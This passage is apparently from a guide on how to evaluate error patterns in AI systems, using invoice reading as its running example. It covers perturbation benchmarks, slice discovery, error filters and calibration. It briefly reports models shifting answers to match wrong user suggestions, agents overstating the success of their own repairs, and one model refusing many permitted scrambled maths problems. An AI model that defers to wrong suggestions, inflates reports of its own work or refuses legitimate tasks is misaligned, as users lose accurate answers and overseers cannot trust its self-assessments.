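Some changes, such as a new typeface or a rephrased question, should leave the correct answer the same, so the firm needs no new answer key. Even without a key, it knows that if the system gives two different answers, at least one is wrong. Other changes, such as altering the prices on an invoice, create a related problem that needs its own correct answer and may be harder than the original.

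Honarvar, Rei and Donaldson studied the second type of change in *The “Question Neighbourhood” Approach for Systematic Evaluation of Code-Generating LLMs*. They wrote 60 templates for short programming questions, such as adding up the even numbers between two positions in a list. They filled in each template with different values to make 100 questions, which they call a neighbourhood. They put every question to 22 models five times at each of two temperature settings and tested the resulting programs automatically.

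The next table sorts the 60 neighbourhoods by GPT-4o's results.

| Result in the neighbourhood | Default temperature | Temperature zero |
|---|---|---|
| Every run right | 13 | 26 |
| Some runs wrong, but every question solved at least once | 26 | 10 |
| At least one question wrong in all five runs, others solved | 19 | 21 |
| Every run wrong | 2 | 3 |

Accuracy was about 84 percent at both settings, but the errors were more concentrated at temperature zero. GPT-4o solved twice as many neighbourhoods perfectly at that setting, and slightly more neighbourhoods had a question it never solved.

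Honarvar and colleagues see failures of the third kind as possible gaps in a model's ability to generalise. One of their examples is a question about counting the blocks of a grid that contain exactly p numbers. Llama-3.1-405B wrote a correct program all five times for p = 107 and a wrong one all five times for p = 111. The difference could be chance, as with the poor scans that System C misread five times, even though it looks like a weakness specific to 111. If the model had a 50 percent chance of writing a correct program for any value, it would be right all five times on about three values in 100 and wrong all five times on about three others.

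The same problem affects the classification. If a model had a 60 percent chance of answering each of the 100 questions correctly, it would fail at least one of them five times in a row, by chance, in 64 percent of such neighbourhoods. With a 90 percent chance on each question, this would almost never happen. A question the model always fails is therefore good evidence of a specific weakness only if the model solves nearly all the others.

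Errors that share a recognisable cause are more convincing. Several models failed when the two positions in a question were identical or adjacent, or when the first was 0. One question asked for a function that returns the positive numbers from position 0 to position 1 of a list. Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote a program that counted from the first number to the second, so the list 4, 6, 8 produced 4, 5, 6 instead of 4, 6. Another question asked how many subsets of size p a set has. Most models wrote programs that listed every subset when p was above 60, which used too much time or memory. Changing p therefore changed how much the choice of method mattered.

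All 22 models date from 2024 or earlier, and none was a reasoning model, so the error rates are out of date. The validation is still a useful example of how to catch faulty tests. Two experienced programmers solved a version of every question before the experiment, and their answers led the team to reword ten questions and correct ten automatic tests.

### Probability puzzles

Avena, Bet and Busoni (2026), in *How reliable are LLMs when it comes to playing dice?*, tested newer models from eight companies, including ChatGPT 5.4 and Gemini 3.1. They ran each model with and without step-by-step reasoning, four times per problem. Average accuracy was 96 percent on 50 standard exercises from a university textbook and 59 percent on 20 counterintuitive problems. ChatGPT 5.4 with reasoning had the best result on the counterintuitive problems, at 84 percent.

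The counterintuitive problems are not altered versions of the textbook exercises, so this comparison is not paired. Avena and colleagues chose or wrote them to provoke mistakes and disguised the well-known ones. The 37-point gap therefore combines the effects of misleading intuition, unfamiliar wording and any other differences between the two sets. It does show that a system can score high on textbook exercises and still make frequent errors on problems that need only elementary probability.

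#### Disguised classics

The study also compared famous puzzles with versions disguised by a new story. With one exception, the models solved the famous versions almost perfectly, but performance on the disguised versions was more than 20 percent lower on average. Stronger models sometimes recognised the original anyway, so unfamiliarity may have a larger effect than the measured drop.

At least one disguised problem changed more than the story. In the Monty Hall problem, a contestant picks one of three doors, and a host who knows where the car is opens another door that has no car behind it. Switching to the remaining door wins the car two times out of three. In the altered version, the contestant wants the "golden" sheep, which the host cannot tell from the ordinary one. The host randomly opens one of the other doors that hide a sheep, revealing the ordinary one.

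The contestant should now stay. If the first door hides the golden sheep, the host always reveals the ordinary sheep. If it hides the car, the host does so only half the time. The first door is therefore twice as likely to hide the golden sheep as the car, and staying wins two times out of three. Several models still recommended switching, which suggests they followed the solution to the original puzzle. But the altered puzzle also takes an extra step of reasoning, so wording alone does not explain the error.

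#### Wrong suggestions in the question

In another experiment, Avena and colleagues left the problem unchanged but added a user's opinion that gave a wrong answer. Relative to the original result, accuracy fell by 11 percent when the opinion contained only the answer, by 7 percent when it included a faulty argument written by the researchers, and by 34 percent when it was a wrong answer produced by another model. A 34 percent fall would take a system from 59 percent accuracy to about 39 percent. Every model lost accuracy, and step-by-step reasoning did not clearly help.

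The wrong answers from other models may have been more persuasive because their arguments were more plausible. But these suggestions could also differ from the others in the answer they proposed, so the experiment does not isolate the effect of the argument. Even so, when the firm uses one system to check another, the second should read the invoice without seeing the first system's amount, because a wrong amount could influence its reading.

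### From early language models to current ones

*Embers of Autoregression* (2023) traced weaknesses of language models to their training in predicting the next word. On this view, a model should do better on tasks and answers that are common in its training text. For example, it should be better at decoding a message whose letters have been shifted by 13 places, a well-known code, than one shifted by 12 places, which is much rarer but no harder in principle. In *When a language model is optimized for reasoning* (2024), McCoy, Yao and colleagues found that OpenAI's reasoning model o1 performed better than earlier models but still did worse on rare examples and tasks than on common ones. It also used more tokens to reason about the rare ones.

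*GSM-Symbolic* (2024), a benchmark from Apple, turned 100 school maths problems into templates with changeable names and numbers. The basic version changed names and numbers together, so it is hard to tell whether the wording or the arithmetic caused a model's errors. In a separate test, adding a single clause that seemed relevant but was not reduced accuracy by up to 65 percent.

#### Rewording with the numbers fixed

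*MathRobust-LV* (Kirtane, Khanna and Relan, 2025) changed the wording of 130 high-school math problems but kept the numbers and the answers fixed. Each problem was rewritten in four ways, for instance by turning a problem about dog walkers into one about book collectors. Among 34 models, the largest fall in accuracy was from 75 to 64 percent, for a small model with 1.5 billion parameters. GPT-5 fell from 97.7 to 96.9 percent, and Gemini 2.5 Pro rose from 96.1 to 96.4 percent.

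GPT-5's score fell by the equivalent of one problem in 130, which is too little to show any effect. Six models did slightly better on the new versions, which suggests that some of the smaller changes are due to chance. The averages still rule out a large net loss from ordinary rewording for the two strongest models on this kind of problem.

Letting a model use a calculator or write a program does not necessarily make it less sensitive to such changes. *Reasoning, Code, or Both?* (2026) found that models were less robust when they solved GSM-Symbolic problems by writing code than when they reasoned step by step. If a model misunderstands the problem, it sets up the wrong calculation, and accurate arithmetic does not correct that.

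#### Different weak spots

In *Measuring Stability and Failure Behavior in Language Models Under Structured Perturbations*, Golsefid (2026) made several kinds of changes to the 100 original problems on which GSM-Symbolic is based. The table gives accuracy in percent, weighted toward versions whose text changed more.

| Change | o4-mini | Gemini 2.5 Flash | GPT-4o mini | Phi-4-mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
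| None | 98.0 | 94.3 | 89.3 | 72.3 |
| Rewording | 96.5 | 91.7 | 86.7 | 68.5 |
| Typing errors | 98.9 | 93.5 | 85.3 | 47.2 |
| Layout | 98.5 | 94.6 | 81.2 | 73.2 |
| Irrelevant sentences | 96.6 | 94.7 | 68.3 | 72.9 |
| Longer text | 99.0 | 93.4 | 64.8 | 77.6 |
| Contradictory instructions | 87.1 | 74.0 | 69.2 | 56.1 |

Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-4o mini differ by only five points on the original problems, but by nearly 29 on the longer versions. A firm with long, cluttered invoices would learn little about this difference from the ordinary accuracy figures. Small differences in the table are less informative, because automatic checks rejected about a fifth of the generated versions and some problems may therefore count more heavily in one row than another. This could be why Phi-4-mini appears to do better with longer text.

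Golsefid also made some problems impossible to answer. The models usually flagged missing information, but o4-mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-4o mini flagged an impossible premise only 7 to 8 percent of the time. Otherwise, they generally calculated an answer. A language model scored these responses. None of the four tested models is current, so newer systems need their own test.

#### Scrambled competition problems

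*Robust Reasoning Benchmark* (Golikov, Opryshko and colleagues, 2026) tested more recent models on problems from the AIME mathematics competition, scrambled in 13 ways, such as reversing the order of the words or weaving two problems together. Each prompt included instructions for undoing the change. GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro were largely unaffected. Open models lost up to 54 percent of their accuracy on average, and some failed completely on certain changes.

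Claude Opus 4.6 refused many of the scrambled problems. A refusal is easier for a firm to handle than a wrong answer because it shows which cases need a person. The drops in accuracy don't measure reasoning alone, because the model also had to unscramble the text, and the researchers counted an answer as wrong if the model reached its length limit before finishing.

A second experiment avoided the extra decoding work by placing other complete problems before the one being scored. The open models became less accurate on the final problem, although its text had not changed. A firm that sends several invoices in one request can check for the same effect by sending some of them separately.

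### How often the feature occurs in real work

These experiments can show that a feature causes errors in a particular model, but the size of the effect is not the number of errors that a user will see. For a change that adds errors, that number also depends on how often the feature occurs:

extra errors = number of cases × share with the feature × fall in accuracy caused by it

Suppose turning a scan upside down lowers accuracy by 50 percentage points, but only one invoice in 1,000 arrives that way. The firm can expect an average of 0.5 extra errors per 1,000 invoices. An unusual date format that lowers accuracy by three points but appears on 40 percent of invoices would cause 12 extra errors per 1,000.

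Researchers often choose values that are likely to cause errors. Honarvar and colleagues deliberately included unusual ranges, and they acknowledge that a human programmer would be unlikely to ask some of the questions. They expect such questions to be more common when software generates the requests. Readers therefore cannot use the share of difficult values in this test to estimate the share in a company's work.

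The formula also assumes that the feature has the same effect on real invoices as in the experiment. A clerk who copies clean printouts by hand can test the effect of neat handwriting, but not of a tradesman's scrawl on a stained form. The firm should use its own documents where it can, and have a clerk record how often each tested feature appears in a random sample of recent invoices. This kind of test still can't measure the effect of features that nobody thought to alter.

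## Searches for kinds of case with high error rates

To find weaknesses that nobody suspects, the firm can search a large set of past results for kinds of invoice that the system often misreads. But a search through many kinds will also turn up some that the system misread often only by chance, so the firm has to check what it finds.

### What counts as a weak slice

Eyuboglu, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Domino*, define the target of such a search formally. A slice is weak if

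accuracy on the slice < accuracy on all other cases − ε

where ε is a margin that the user sets. In their own tests it was ten percentage points. System C's poor scans are a weak slice, because the system reads 54 percent of them correctly and 99 percent of the clean printouts. System A has no weak slice, since p is 0.9 on every invoice, although some groups will still look weak in a test of limited size.

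Other studies compare the slice with the average of all cases, including the slice itself. For the poor scans, this gives a gap of 36 points instead of 45, because the poor scans lower the average.

A slice with a wide gap still contains few errors if such cases are rare, as with the upside-down scans.

### Ways to form the groups

The easiest approach uses categories that the firm already records, such as supplier, language or number of pages. Yang, Hong and colleagues (2024), in *What Is Wrong with My Model?*, examined 20 popular text projects on ZenoHub, a website for sharing evaluations of AI models, and found 17 kinds of category. Almost all came from existing labels, such as the subject of a text, or from a few lines of code, such as its length. These categories miss groups that only a reader would notice. For example, an invoice's file may record the supplier and the date but not whether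 the invoice is handwritten.

A system may also be accurate on handwriting and on photographs but fail on photographed handwriting. The SliceLine method (Sagadeeva and Boehm, 2021) searches for such combinations of attributes. With 20 yes-or-no attributes there are 40 single conditions, 760 pairs and 9,120 triples. In *Measurement Under Selection* (2026), Repantis, Gawde and Singh ran SliceLine on a language model's answers to 115 questions about long documents. SliceLine found a combination of three properties with an error rate of 93 percent, compared with 51 percent for all the questions. With so many combinations to choose from, the result could easily be due to chance.

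#### Clusters of similar cases

Photographs and free text often have no recorded attributes. Domino, the method named in the 2022 paper's title, first turns each input into an embedding, a list of numbers chosen so that similar inputs have similar lists. It then clusters inputs that are similar in content and in how the model classified them. The embeddings cover text as well as images, so Domino can propose a description of each cluster by finding the words whose embeddings are closest to it.

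Some models that detect collapsed lungs on chest X-rays had a high error rate on one such kind of case. Doctors often treat a collapsed lung with a chest drain, and these models learned to use the drain as a sign of the condition. They therefore often missed collapsed lungs in patients who did not yet have a drain. Hospital records may not identify which X-rays show a drain.

Eyuboglu and colleagues tested Domino in 1,235 settings with a known weak slice. They created these slices by making a kind of case rare in the training data, linking it to a misleading feature or giving it wrong labels. Domino found the slice in 36 percent of the settings, 12 percentage points more than earlier methods. A search like this can therefore easily miss a weak slice. The models tested classified images and recordings of brain activity, so the success rate may differ for language models.

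*BehaviorBox* (Tjuatja and Neubig, 2025) adapts the idea to compare two language models. It finds groups of words in context that one model predicts better than the other. For example, larger models were better at predicting archaic spellings. This can help a firm choose between two models, but it does not show where either one makes errors.

#### Groups described in words

Yang and colleagues' tool, SemSlicer, lets the user name a group in ordinary words and has a language model decide which cases belong to it. A keyword search can miss many of those cases. In a set of hotel reviews, searching for "location" found only 6 percent of the reviews about location, and a longer list of related words found 65 percent.

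SemSlicer's labels varied in accuracy. On a scale where 100 means perfect agreement with the reference labels, its best version averaged 76 over 26 slices, but no version scored above 33 for online comments that mention men. Still, SemSlicer identified all seven slices on which the tested models did significantly worse, with one false alarm. The researchers estimated that labelling one slice in 6,000 comments cost between 26 cents and 10 dollars, compared with 432 dollars for human workers. They used language models from 2024 or earlier, and current ones may label more accurately.

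Wrong labels usually make a weak slice look stronger than it is. Suppose a model flags 160 of System C's 200 poor scans and mistakenly flags 40 clean printouts. System C is 63 percent accurate on the flagged invoices and 97 percent accurate on the others, so the measured gap is 34 points instead of the true 45.

When a person has to label the cases, an algorithm can choose those for which a label would help most, usually the ones it is least sure about. Zhang, Wald and colleagues (2025) tested this on online comments in *Active Slice Discovery in Large Language Models*. For a slice based on readers' "disagree" reactions, their best set-up was 85.8 percent accurate at recognising which comments belonged to the slice, with labels for only 250 of 12,504 comments. Such a figure can mislead if the slice is small. If only 15 percent of comments belonged to it, an algorithm that always answered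 "no" would be 85 percent accurate. The experiment used slices that people had already defined, so it does not show that the method can discover unknown ones.

### Errors sorted without the successes

Some tools analyze only the failures. *ErrorMap and ErrorAtlas* describes a method in which a language model reads each wrong answer along with the question and, where possible, correct answers from other models. The model identifies the first major mistake and gives it a short label. It then merges these labels into broader categories and assigns every error to one of them. The method produced 17 categories from about 7,000 failures. The most common was faulty logical reasoning, followed by leaving out something the question required, which the paper describes as a neglected problem.

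A developer can use such a list to decide what to repair, but the firm can't use it to decide which invoices to send to a clerk. "Missing required element" describes the system's answer, so nobody can see it on an invoice before the system has read it. The list also gives each category's share of the errors rather than its error rate. A category with a larger share of the errors can have a lower error rate, as in this invented month for a system that is 90 percent accurate.

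| Kind of invoice | Share of invoices | Share of errors | Error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Digital files | 60% | 45% | 7.5% |
| Phone photographs | 30% | 30% | 10% |
| Handwritten | 10% | 25% | 25% |

Someone who sorted only the 100 errors would find more digital files than anything else and might send those to the clerk, although the system reads them best. The calculation that corrects this is

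error rate of a group = overall error rate × share of errors in the group / share of cases in the group

and it requires a count of the cases that the system got right.

The same problem affects patterns that people infer from a few striking mistakes. Zhang and colleagues asked GPT-5 for a one-word answer to whether London or Montreal is further north, and it chose Montreal. It also gave the wrong direction for a move from Ulaanbaatar to Paris. Both mistakes would make sense if the model assumed that the colder city is further north. That rule gives the right answer for Oslo and Rome and fails only when the colder city is further south, and the model might still answer correctly for many pairs of that kind. To find out, a tester would have to ask about a range of them and count the correct answers as well as the mistakes.

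### Simple filters for repeated errors

In *Learning the Error Patterns of Language Models*, Kim and colleagues propose PALLA, a method that uses both failures and successes. PALLA is the most direct test of their claim that a model fails in a few repeated ways in a given domain.

The method starts with an automatic checker, such as a compiler that reports faults in a program, which sorts a sample of the model's outputs into valid and invalid and groups the invalid ones by type of error. A second model, GPT-5.4-mini, then writes short programs called filters, each recognising one pattern of error. PALLA keeps a filter only if it catches some of the invalid outputs and rejects no more than about 1 percent of the valid ones. When the first model is used again, the filters check its output as it appears, and the software discards the attempt and starts another as soon as a filter recognises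 an error.

Kim and colleagues tested five small open models with between 1.5 and 14 billion parameters. The four domains were:

- MLIR, a language used inside software for machine learning, where a program had to compile
- molecules written as text, which had to be chemically valid and score well as potential drugs
- summaries of conversations with a personnel department, which must not reveal names or contact details
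- programs in TypeScript, a common language for websites, which also had to compile

The table shows the percentage of each model's errors that its three most active filters caught, with the percentage for all its filters in brackets.

| Domain | Qwen 1.5B | Qwen 7B | Qwen 14B | Llama 8B | Gemma 12B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MLIR | 33.5 (74.7) | 51.7 (74.2) | 40.0 (84.8) | 22.0 (49.2) | 27.3 (64.2) |
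| Molecules | 16.8 (44.9) | 35.5 (58.1) | 38.4 (46.5) | 48.2 (59.6) | 62.4 (74.3) |
| Summaries | 75.5 (95.3) | 48.8 (92.7) | 42.3 (82.7) | 32.3 (90.8) | 33.3 (55.6) |
| TypeScript | 75.2 (99.3) | 16.5 (71.3) | 35.9 (74.4) | 57.5 (94.1) | 0.0 (4.0) |

Qwen 7B had 20 filters for MLIR, and three of them caught 51.7 percent of the errors. If each filter had caught an equal and separate share, three would have caught about 11 percent. One filter, which looks for three operations that do not exist in the language, caught about a third of the errors. In the median combination of model and domain, three filters caught about 37 percent.

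The filters for Gemma 12B on TypeScript caught almost nothing because 95 percent of the model's programs already compiled. PALLA had only 25 invalid programs to learn from, so the result does not show that the remaining errors were scattered.

In a fifth domain, database queries, Llama 8B's filters caught only 8.7 percent of its errors, although the model often repeated the same one. Its queries used the column name "status" when the correct name was "statusId". Because both names start with "status", a filter that reads from left to right would also have blocked the correct one. A low figure can therefore reflect the limits of the filters rather than a lack of repeated errors.

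#### Filters on other models

Filters often worked poorly on models other than the one they came from. A model's own filters caught 69 percent of its MLIR errors on average, but filters from other models caught only 24 percent. For molecules, the figures were 57 and 14 percent. Filters for summaries transferred better, at 83 and 68 percent, because all five models mostly made the same mistake, revealing names.

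TypeScript filters seemed to transfer almost perfectly, but some of them also rejected good programs. One filter for Qwen 1.5B blocked any output that began with a blank space or line, because that model almost never produced a valid program after such a start. Gemma often produces valid programs that begin this way. A firm that switches to another model, or perhaps even to a new version of the same one, should therefore retest its filters on valid outputs as well as on errors.

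#### What the filters can and cannot show

The results support the claim that errors cluster, at least for these models and for errors that a program can detect. The TypeScript and summary tests are especially useful because they used different tasks from those on which PALLA had learned its filters, and the patterns still carried over.

For MLIR and molecules, however, the models received only a general request to produce a valid program or molecule, so the errors cluster within repeated runs of much the same task. This shows that errors take similar forms, but not that some kinds of request fail more often than others. If a system made the same mistake at random on one invoice in ten, for example, a filter could catch the errors, but the firm could not know beforehand which invoices to send to a clerk.

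Most of the errors were also errors of form. Filters increased the number of TypeScript programs that compiled, but with ten attempts at each of the 50 programming tasks, four of the five models solved at most two more. If an invoice reader returns a plausible but wrong amount, a compiler or format check would not detect the error.

Removing one kind of error can expose another. In 500 TypeScript programs by Qwen 1.5B, the first round of filters cut one type of syntax error from 260 cases to 7, but another type of error rose from 23 to 51. Kim and colleagues therefore learned filters in three rounds. The share of Qwen's programs that compiled rose from 16 to 70 percent, but the model had to produce about ten times as much text per finished program because the software discarded so many attempts.

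None of the five models was close to the frontier in 2026, so the PALLA results do not show whether the errors of frontier models cluster as strongly. Stronger models also make fewer errors to learn from. If a system is 99 percent accurate and one pattern accounts for a fifth of its errors, the firm can expect to see that pattern only twice in 1,000 outputs, and would need about 10,000 outputs to collect 20 examples. A search for patterns in such a model therefore probably needs a much larger sample, or one with a higher share of difficult cases.

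### False alarms

Statistical tests commonly use a 5 percent level, so a group with no real weakness has a 5 percent chance of being flagged as weak. If the firm tests 200 groups and none is weak, it should expect about ten false alarms. If the tests are independent, the chance of no false alarms is less than 1 in 25,000.

These false alarms can look serious. System A is equally accurate on every kind of invoice, but it has a 2.5 percent chance of making ten or more errors in a slice of 50. Among 200 such slices, about five would show an accuracy of 80 percent or less. An analyst who reported only the worst slice would also overstate its error rate, because it ranked worst partly through bad luck.

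The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, a standard remedy, asks for stronger evidence when there are more slices. It uses p-values, where a p-value is the chance of seeing a difference at least this large if the slice had no real effect on errors. It ranks the slices from the smallest p-value to the largest and finds the last rank r for which

p-value at rank r ≤ q × r / number of slices

It then reports every slice up to that rank. With 200 slices and q = 0.1, a slice that passes alone needs a p-value of 0.0005 or less, but if the tenth-ranked slice has a p-value of 0.005 or less, the first ten all pass. Under suitable conditions, this keeps the average share of reported findings that are false below 10 percent.

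#### Decoys and fresh cases

Repantis and colleagues propose another check, called JANUS, which compares the real slices with artificial ones. The auditor first fixes a list of yes-or-no properties and divides the cases into a discovery set and a holdout set. For the property "handwritten", for example, JANUS shuffles the yes and no labels at random among the invoices in the discovery set but leaves the errors where they are. The invoices now labeled yes form a decoy, a group of the same size as the real slice whose error rate can differ from that of the other invoices only by chance.

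JANUS makes many decoys and counts how many show a difference as large as a given threshold:

estimated false share = (real properties / decoys) × decoys that pass / real properties that pass

Suppose there are 40 real properties and 200 decoys. At a threshold of 15 percentage points, 8 real properties and 10 decoys pass. There are five times as many decoys as real properties, so about 2 of the 8 are probably false, or 25 percent. At 20 points, 5 real properties and 2 decoys pass, so the estimate falls to 8 percent. JANUS uses the lowest threshold at which the estimate is no more than 10 percent.

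A property that passes must also pass a test on the holdout set, which was not used to select it. The same group must again have the higher error rate, by at least ten points, and both groups must contain enough cases.

The researchers first tried JANUS on 160 questions that asked Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model from Anthropic, to find a code in a set of linked tables. They designed the set to include a kind of question that the model would often get wrong. The model was wrong on 65 percent of the questions that needed a long chain of lookups and on 7.5 percent of the others. JANUS confirmed six patterns, but five of them involved long chains and probably reflect the same weakness.

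On samples from two public benchmarks, MuSiQue and LongBench v2, it confirmed none. In a separate analysis of LongBench with 34 properties, 20 differed by at least ten points in the discovery set. Only one of these also stood out from the decoys, and its difference fell from 36 points in the discovery set to 5 in the holdout set, which shows why the second set of cases matters.

The decoys themselves did no better than the standard procedure, Benjamini–Hochberg with q = 0.1, which selected the same six patterns and none on the public benchmarks. To count false alarms, Repantis and colleagues shuffled the errors so that no real pattern remained, then repeated the audit 50,000 times. The table shows how often each method reported at least one pattern before and after the check on the holdout set.

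| Audit | Decoys, before | Decoys, after | Benjamini–Hochberg, before | Benjamini–Hochberg, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linked tables | 11.0% | 3.3% | 5.4% | 1.4% |
| MuSiQue | 9.9% | 2.6% | 6.6% | 1.6% |
| LongBench v2 | 23.0% | 8.5% | 4.6% | 1.4% |

Checking results on new cases reduced false alarms by more than 60 percent in every audit, with either method. Using 1,000 decoys instead of 100 also helped on LongBench v2, but a firm with a fixed list of properties can simply use Benjamini–Hochberg and then check the results on new invoices.

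Strict checks can also miss real weaknesses. In simulations with the same sample sizes, JANUS confirmed a true difference of 15 points less than 10 percent of the time. To be confirmed 80 percent of the time, a difference had to be about 37 points in two of the audits and 47 in the third. The empty results on the public benchmarks therefore don't rule out moderately weak slices. In these simulations, half of the cases had the property and the error rate among the rest was 40 percent, so a firm with a 90 percent-accurate system would need its own calculation.

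### What people infer from a slice

Even when a tool finds a group with many errors, someone usually has to work out what its members have in common. Johnson, Cabrera and colleagues (2023), in *Where Does My Model Underperform?*, tested whether people get this right. They showed each of 15 computer science students 12 groups of photographs on which a model had often failed to recognise an object, such as a giraffe or a pair of skis. Some groups came from Domino, some from a similar method called PlaneSpot, and some were random samples of the model's errors. For each group, the student saw 20 photographs and described the kind of picture on which the model did badly.

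The researchers then collected more photographs that matched each description and measured the model's accuracy on them. They counted a guess as true if accuracy was at least 20 points lower than for the object in general. They found enough matching photographs to check 136 of the 180 guesses.

| Source of the photographs | Guesses that proved true |
|---|---|
| Random errors | 35% |
| PlaneSpot | 49% |
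| Domino | 73% |
| All | 51% |

Only Domino did significantly better than random errors, but more than a quarter of the guesses based on it were still wrong. The study covered one image model and five kinds of object, so these percentages may not apply to groups of invoices or to the errors of a language model.

Guesses were no more reliable when the photographs had a clear theme. When at least 15 of the 20 photographs fitted the student's description, 60 percent of the guesses were true, compared with 61 percent of all guesses based on Domino and PlaneSpot. Three students saw each group of photographs, and all three gave the same description for only a quarter of the Domino and PlaneSpot groups.

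Johnson and colleagues suspect that the tools cause part of the problem. A tool that looks for high error rates may select the pictures of a certain kind that the model got wrong and leave out the ones it got right. The 20 photographs may then all show broccoli on pizza, with the model wrong on most of them, even if it usually recognises broccoli on pizza. The researchers suggest showing users examples that contradict their guess. For instance, a clerk who suspects that the system misreads stamped invoices could take the next 50 stamped invoices, whether or not the system read them correctly, and compare their error rate with that of 50 unstamped ones.

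## Tests of whether failures can be predicted case by case

The firm can know that the system often misreads stamped invoices without knowing which of the next 50 stamped ones it will misread. If the firm could predict individual failures, it could send only those invoices to the clerk. The prediction can come from the system's rating of its own confidence, a separate program trained on past results, or a person who knows the system.

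### Ten invoices with three confidence scores

Suppose the system reads ten invoices, gets the first nine right and misreads the tenth. The table compares three confidence scores it might give.

| | Constant score | Graded score | Inflated score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invoices 1 to 8 (right) | 90% | 100% | 99% |
| Invoice 9 (right) | 90% | 50% | 99% |
| Invoice 10 (wrong) | 90% | 50% | 95% |
| Calibrated | yes | yes | no |
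| AUROC | 0.50 | 0.94 | 1.00 |
| Brier score | 0.090 | 0.050 | 0.090 |

The constant score is calibrated because nine of the ten outputs with 90 percent confidence are right. It is useless for routing because every invoice has the same score. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2026), in *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation*, make the same point about a model that always gives 70 percent confidence and is right 70 percent of the time.

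AUROC, the usual measure of discrimination, is the chance that a randomly chosen correct output has a higher score than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. Under the graded score, invoice 10, the only error, ranks below eight correct invoices and ties with the ninth, so AUROC is 8.5/9 = 0.94. The inflated score ranks the invoices perfectly, although its average of 98.6 percent is well above the system's accuracy. A firm that used the inflated score and sent every invoice below 97 percent to the clerk would catch the error.

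The Brier score combines calibration and discrimination in one number, and lower is better:

Brier score = mean of (confidence − result)², where the result is 1 if right and 0 if wrong

The Brier score is 0.090 for both the constant and the inflated confidence scores, although the constant score is useless for routing and the inflated score is ideal. Another common measure, the expected calibration error, sorts outputs into groups by confidence and averages the gap between confidence and accuracy. Its value depends on the choice of groups. For the inflated score, it is 10.4 points if each distinct score forms a group and 8.6 points if all ten invoices are in a single group.

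Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense argue that two models with 90 percent accuracy are not interchangeable, because one of them may flag its errors. They call this property calibration and consider AUROC, which measures discrimination, less useful in deployment. For routing, however, discrimination matters more, because it separates the errors from the correct outputs. A firm with enough past results can rescale an inflated score, but rescaling can't help if every output gets the same score. Calibration matters when the firm compares the score with its costs, for example to keep only the invoices whose estimated probability of being correct is above 0.9.

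### Coverage and errors at different thresholds

Suppose the system gives each of 1,000 invoices a calibrated score: 99 percent for 500 of them, 95 percent for 200, 90 percent for 150, 70 percent for 100 and 20 percent for 50. It makes 100 errors. The firm accepts the invoices that score at or above a threshold and sends the rest to the clerk.

| Lowest confidence accepted | Coverage | Errors accepted | Error rate of accepted invoices | Extra reviews per extra error caught |
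|---|---|---|---|---|
| No threshold | 100% | 100 | 10.0% | – |
| 70% | 95% | 60 | 6.3% | 1.3 |
| 90% | 85% | 30 | 3.5% | 3.3 |
| 95% | 70% | 15 | 2.1% | 10 |
| 99% | 50% | 5 | 1.0% | 20 |

The first 50 reviews catch 40 errors, while the last 200 catch ten. If a missed error costs as much as ten reviews, thresholds of 90 and 95 percent are equally good, each costing as much as 450 reviews. Accepting everything would cost as much as 1,000 reviews.

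The score in this example has an AUROC of 0.89, higher than any result for a real model below. The highest AUROC a predictor can reach depends partly on the system. With System A, a predictor that sees only the invoice cannot do better than 0.5, except by luck, because p is the same on every invoice. With System B, it could reach 1. With System C, a predictor that could tell poor scans from clean printouts would reach 0.90. A high AUROC is therefore evidence that errors cluster, but a low one may mean either that errors are scattered or that the predictor is poor.

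System C also shows how a high AUROC can mislead. The 0.90 comes entirely from telling the two kinds of invoice apart. Among the poor scans alone, the same predictor has an AUROC of 0.5, so it is no better than chance at identifying which of them the system will misread.

### Models that rate themselves

Developers' documentation seldom includes calibration figures. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense found none in the technical reports for nine model families, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6.

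For *ConfidenceBench* (2026), ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues gave 15 models 200 multiple-choice questions, three times each, and asked them how likely each answer was to be right. The questions were of four kinds: puzzles about moving objects, calculations, requests for a particular word in a well-known book, and facts that a model cannot know, such as the colour of a certain kiosk in Madrid on a certain day.

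Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro had the best Brier score, 0.103. A model that guessed at random among the four options and reported 25 percent confidence each time would average 0.1875, and five of the 15 models did worse than that. The worst was Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, at 0.367, although it was one of the newer models. One volunteer, with internet access and one minute per question, scored 0.105.

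These scores also depend on how hard the questions are. A system that is 90 percent accurate and always states 90 percent confidence has a Brier score of 0.090, which is better than the scores of all 15 models. The test mixes questions a model can work out with questions it can only guess at. A model can gain much of its score by recognising which kind it faces, just as a predictor for System C can by recognising poor scans. The average score does not show how well a model's confidence separates right from wrong answers within a single kind of question, such as calculations.

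#### Agents that judge their own repairs

In *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* (2026), Kaddour, Patel and colleagues studied longer tasks, using 100 software repairs from SWE-bench Pro, a difficult benchmark. An agent attempted each repair, and a second agent built on the same model estimated the chance of success. In one version, the second agent made its estimate before the repair began and saw only the task and the existing program. In another, it made its estimate afterwards and could also read the finished repair. In a third, the team told it to look for bugs in the finished repair before making its estimate.

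| | GPT-5.2-Codex | Gemini 3 Pro | Claude Opus 4.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repairs that succeeded | 35% | 22% | 27% |
| Average estimate after the work | 73% | 77% | 61% |
| AUROC before the work | 0.62 | 0.53 | 0.64 |
| AUROC after the work | 0.58 | 0.51 | 0.55 |
| AUROC after looking for bugs | 0.55 | 0.57 | 0.64 |

All three models were badly overconfident, and none of the estimates separated successes from failures well. Estimates made before the work were slightly better than those made afterwards. With only 100 tasks, the differences could be due to chance, since the 95 percent interval for GPT-5.2-Codex's 0.62 runs from 0.50 to 0.75. Kaddour and colleagues suggest that a plausible-looking repair reassures the reviewer. In one case, a repair failed after a reviewer had given the tidy one-line change an 85 percent chance of success. A reviewer looking for bugs gave it 25 percent, after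 noticing that another part of the program would leave out the new information.

GPT-5.2-Codex is an example of calibration without much discrimination. Rescaling its estimates cut the calibration error from 0.42 to 0.01, but the estimates still separated successes from failures only slightly better than chance, because rescaling doesn't change their order. Telling the model to look for bugs added no information either, since it lowered the estimates by about the same amount for good and bad repairs. For the other two models, the same instruction lowered estimates more for bad repairs, though again the difference could be chance.

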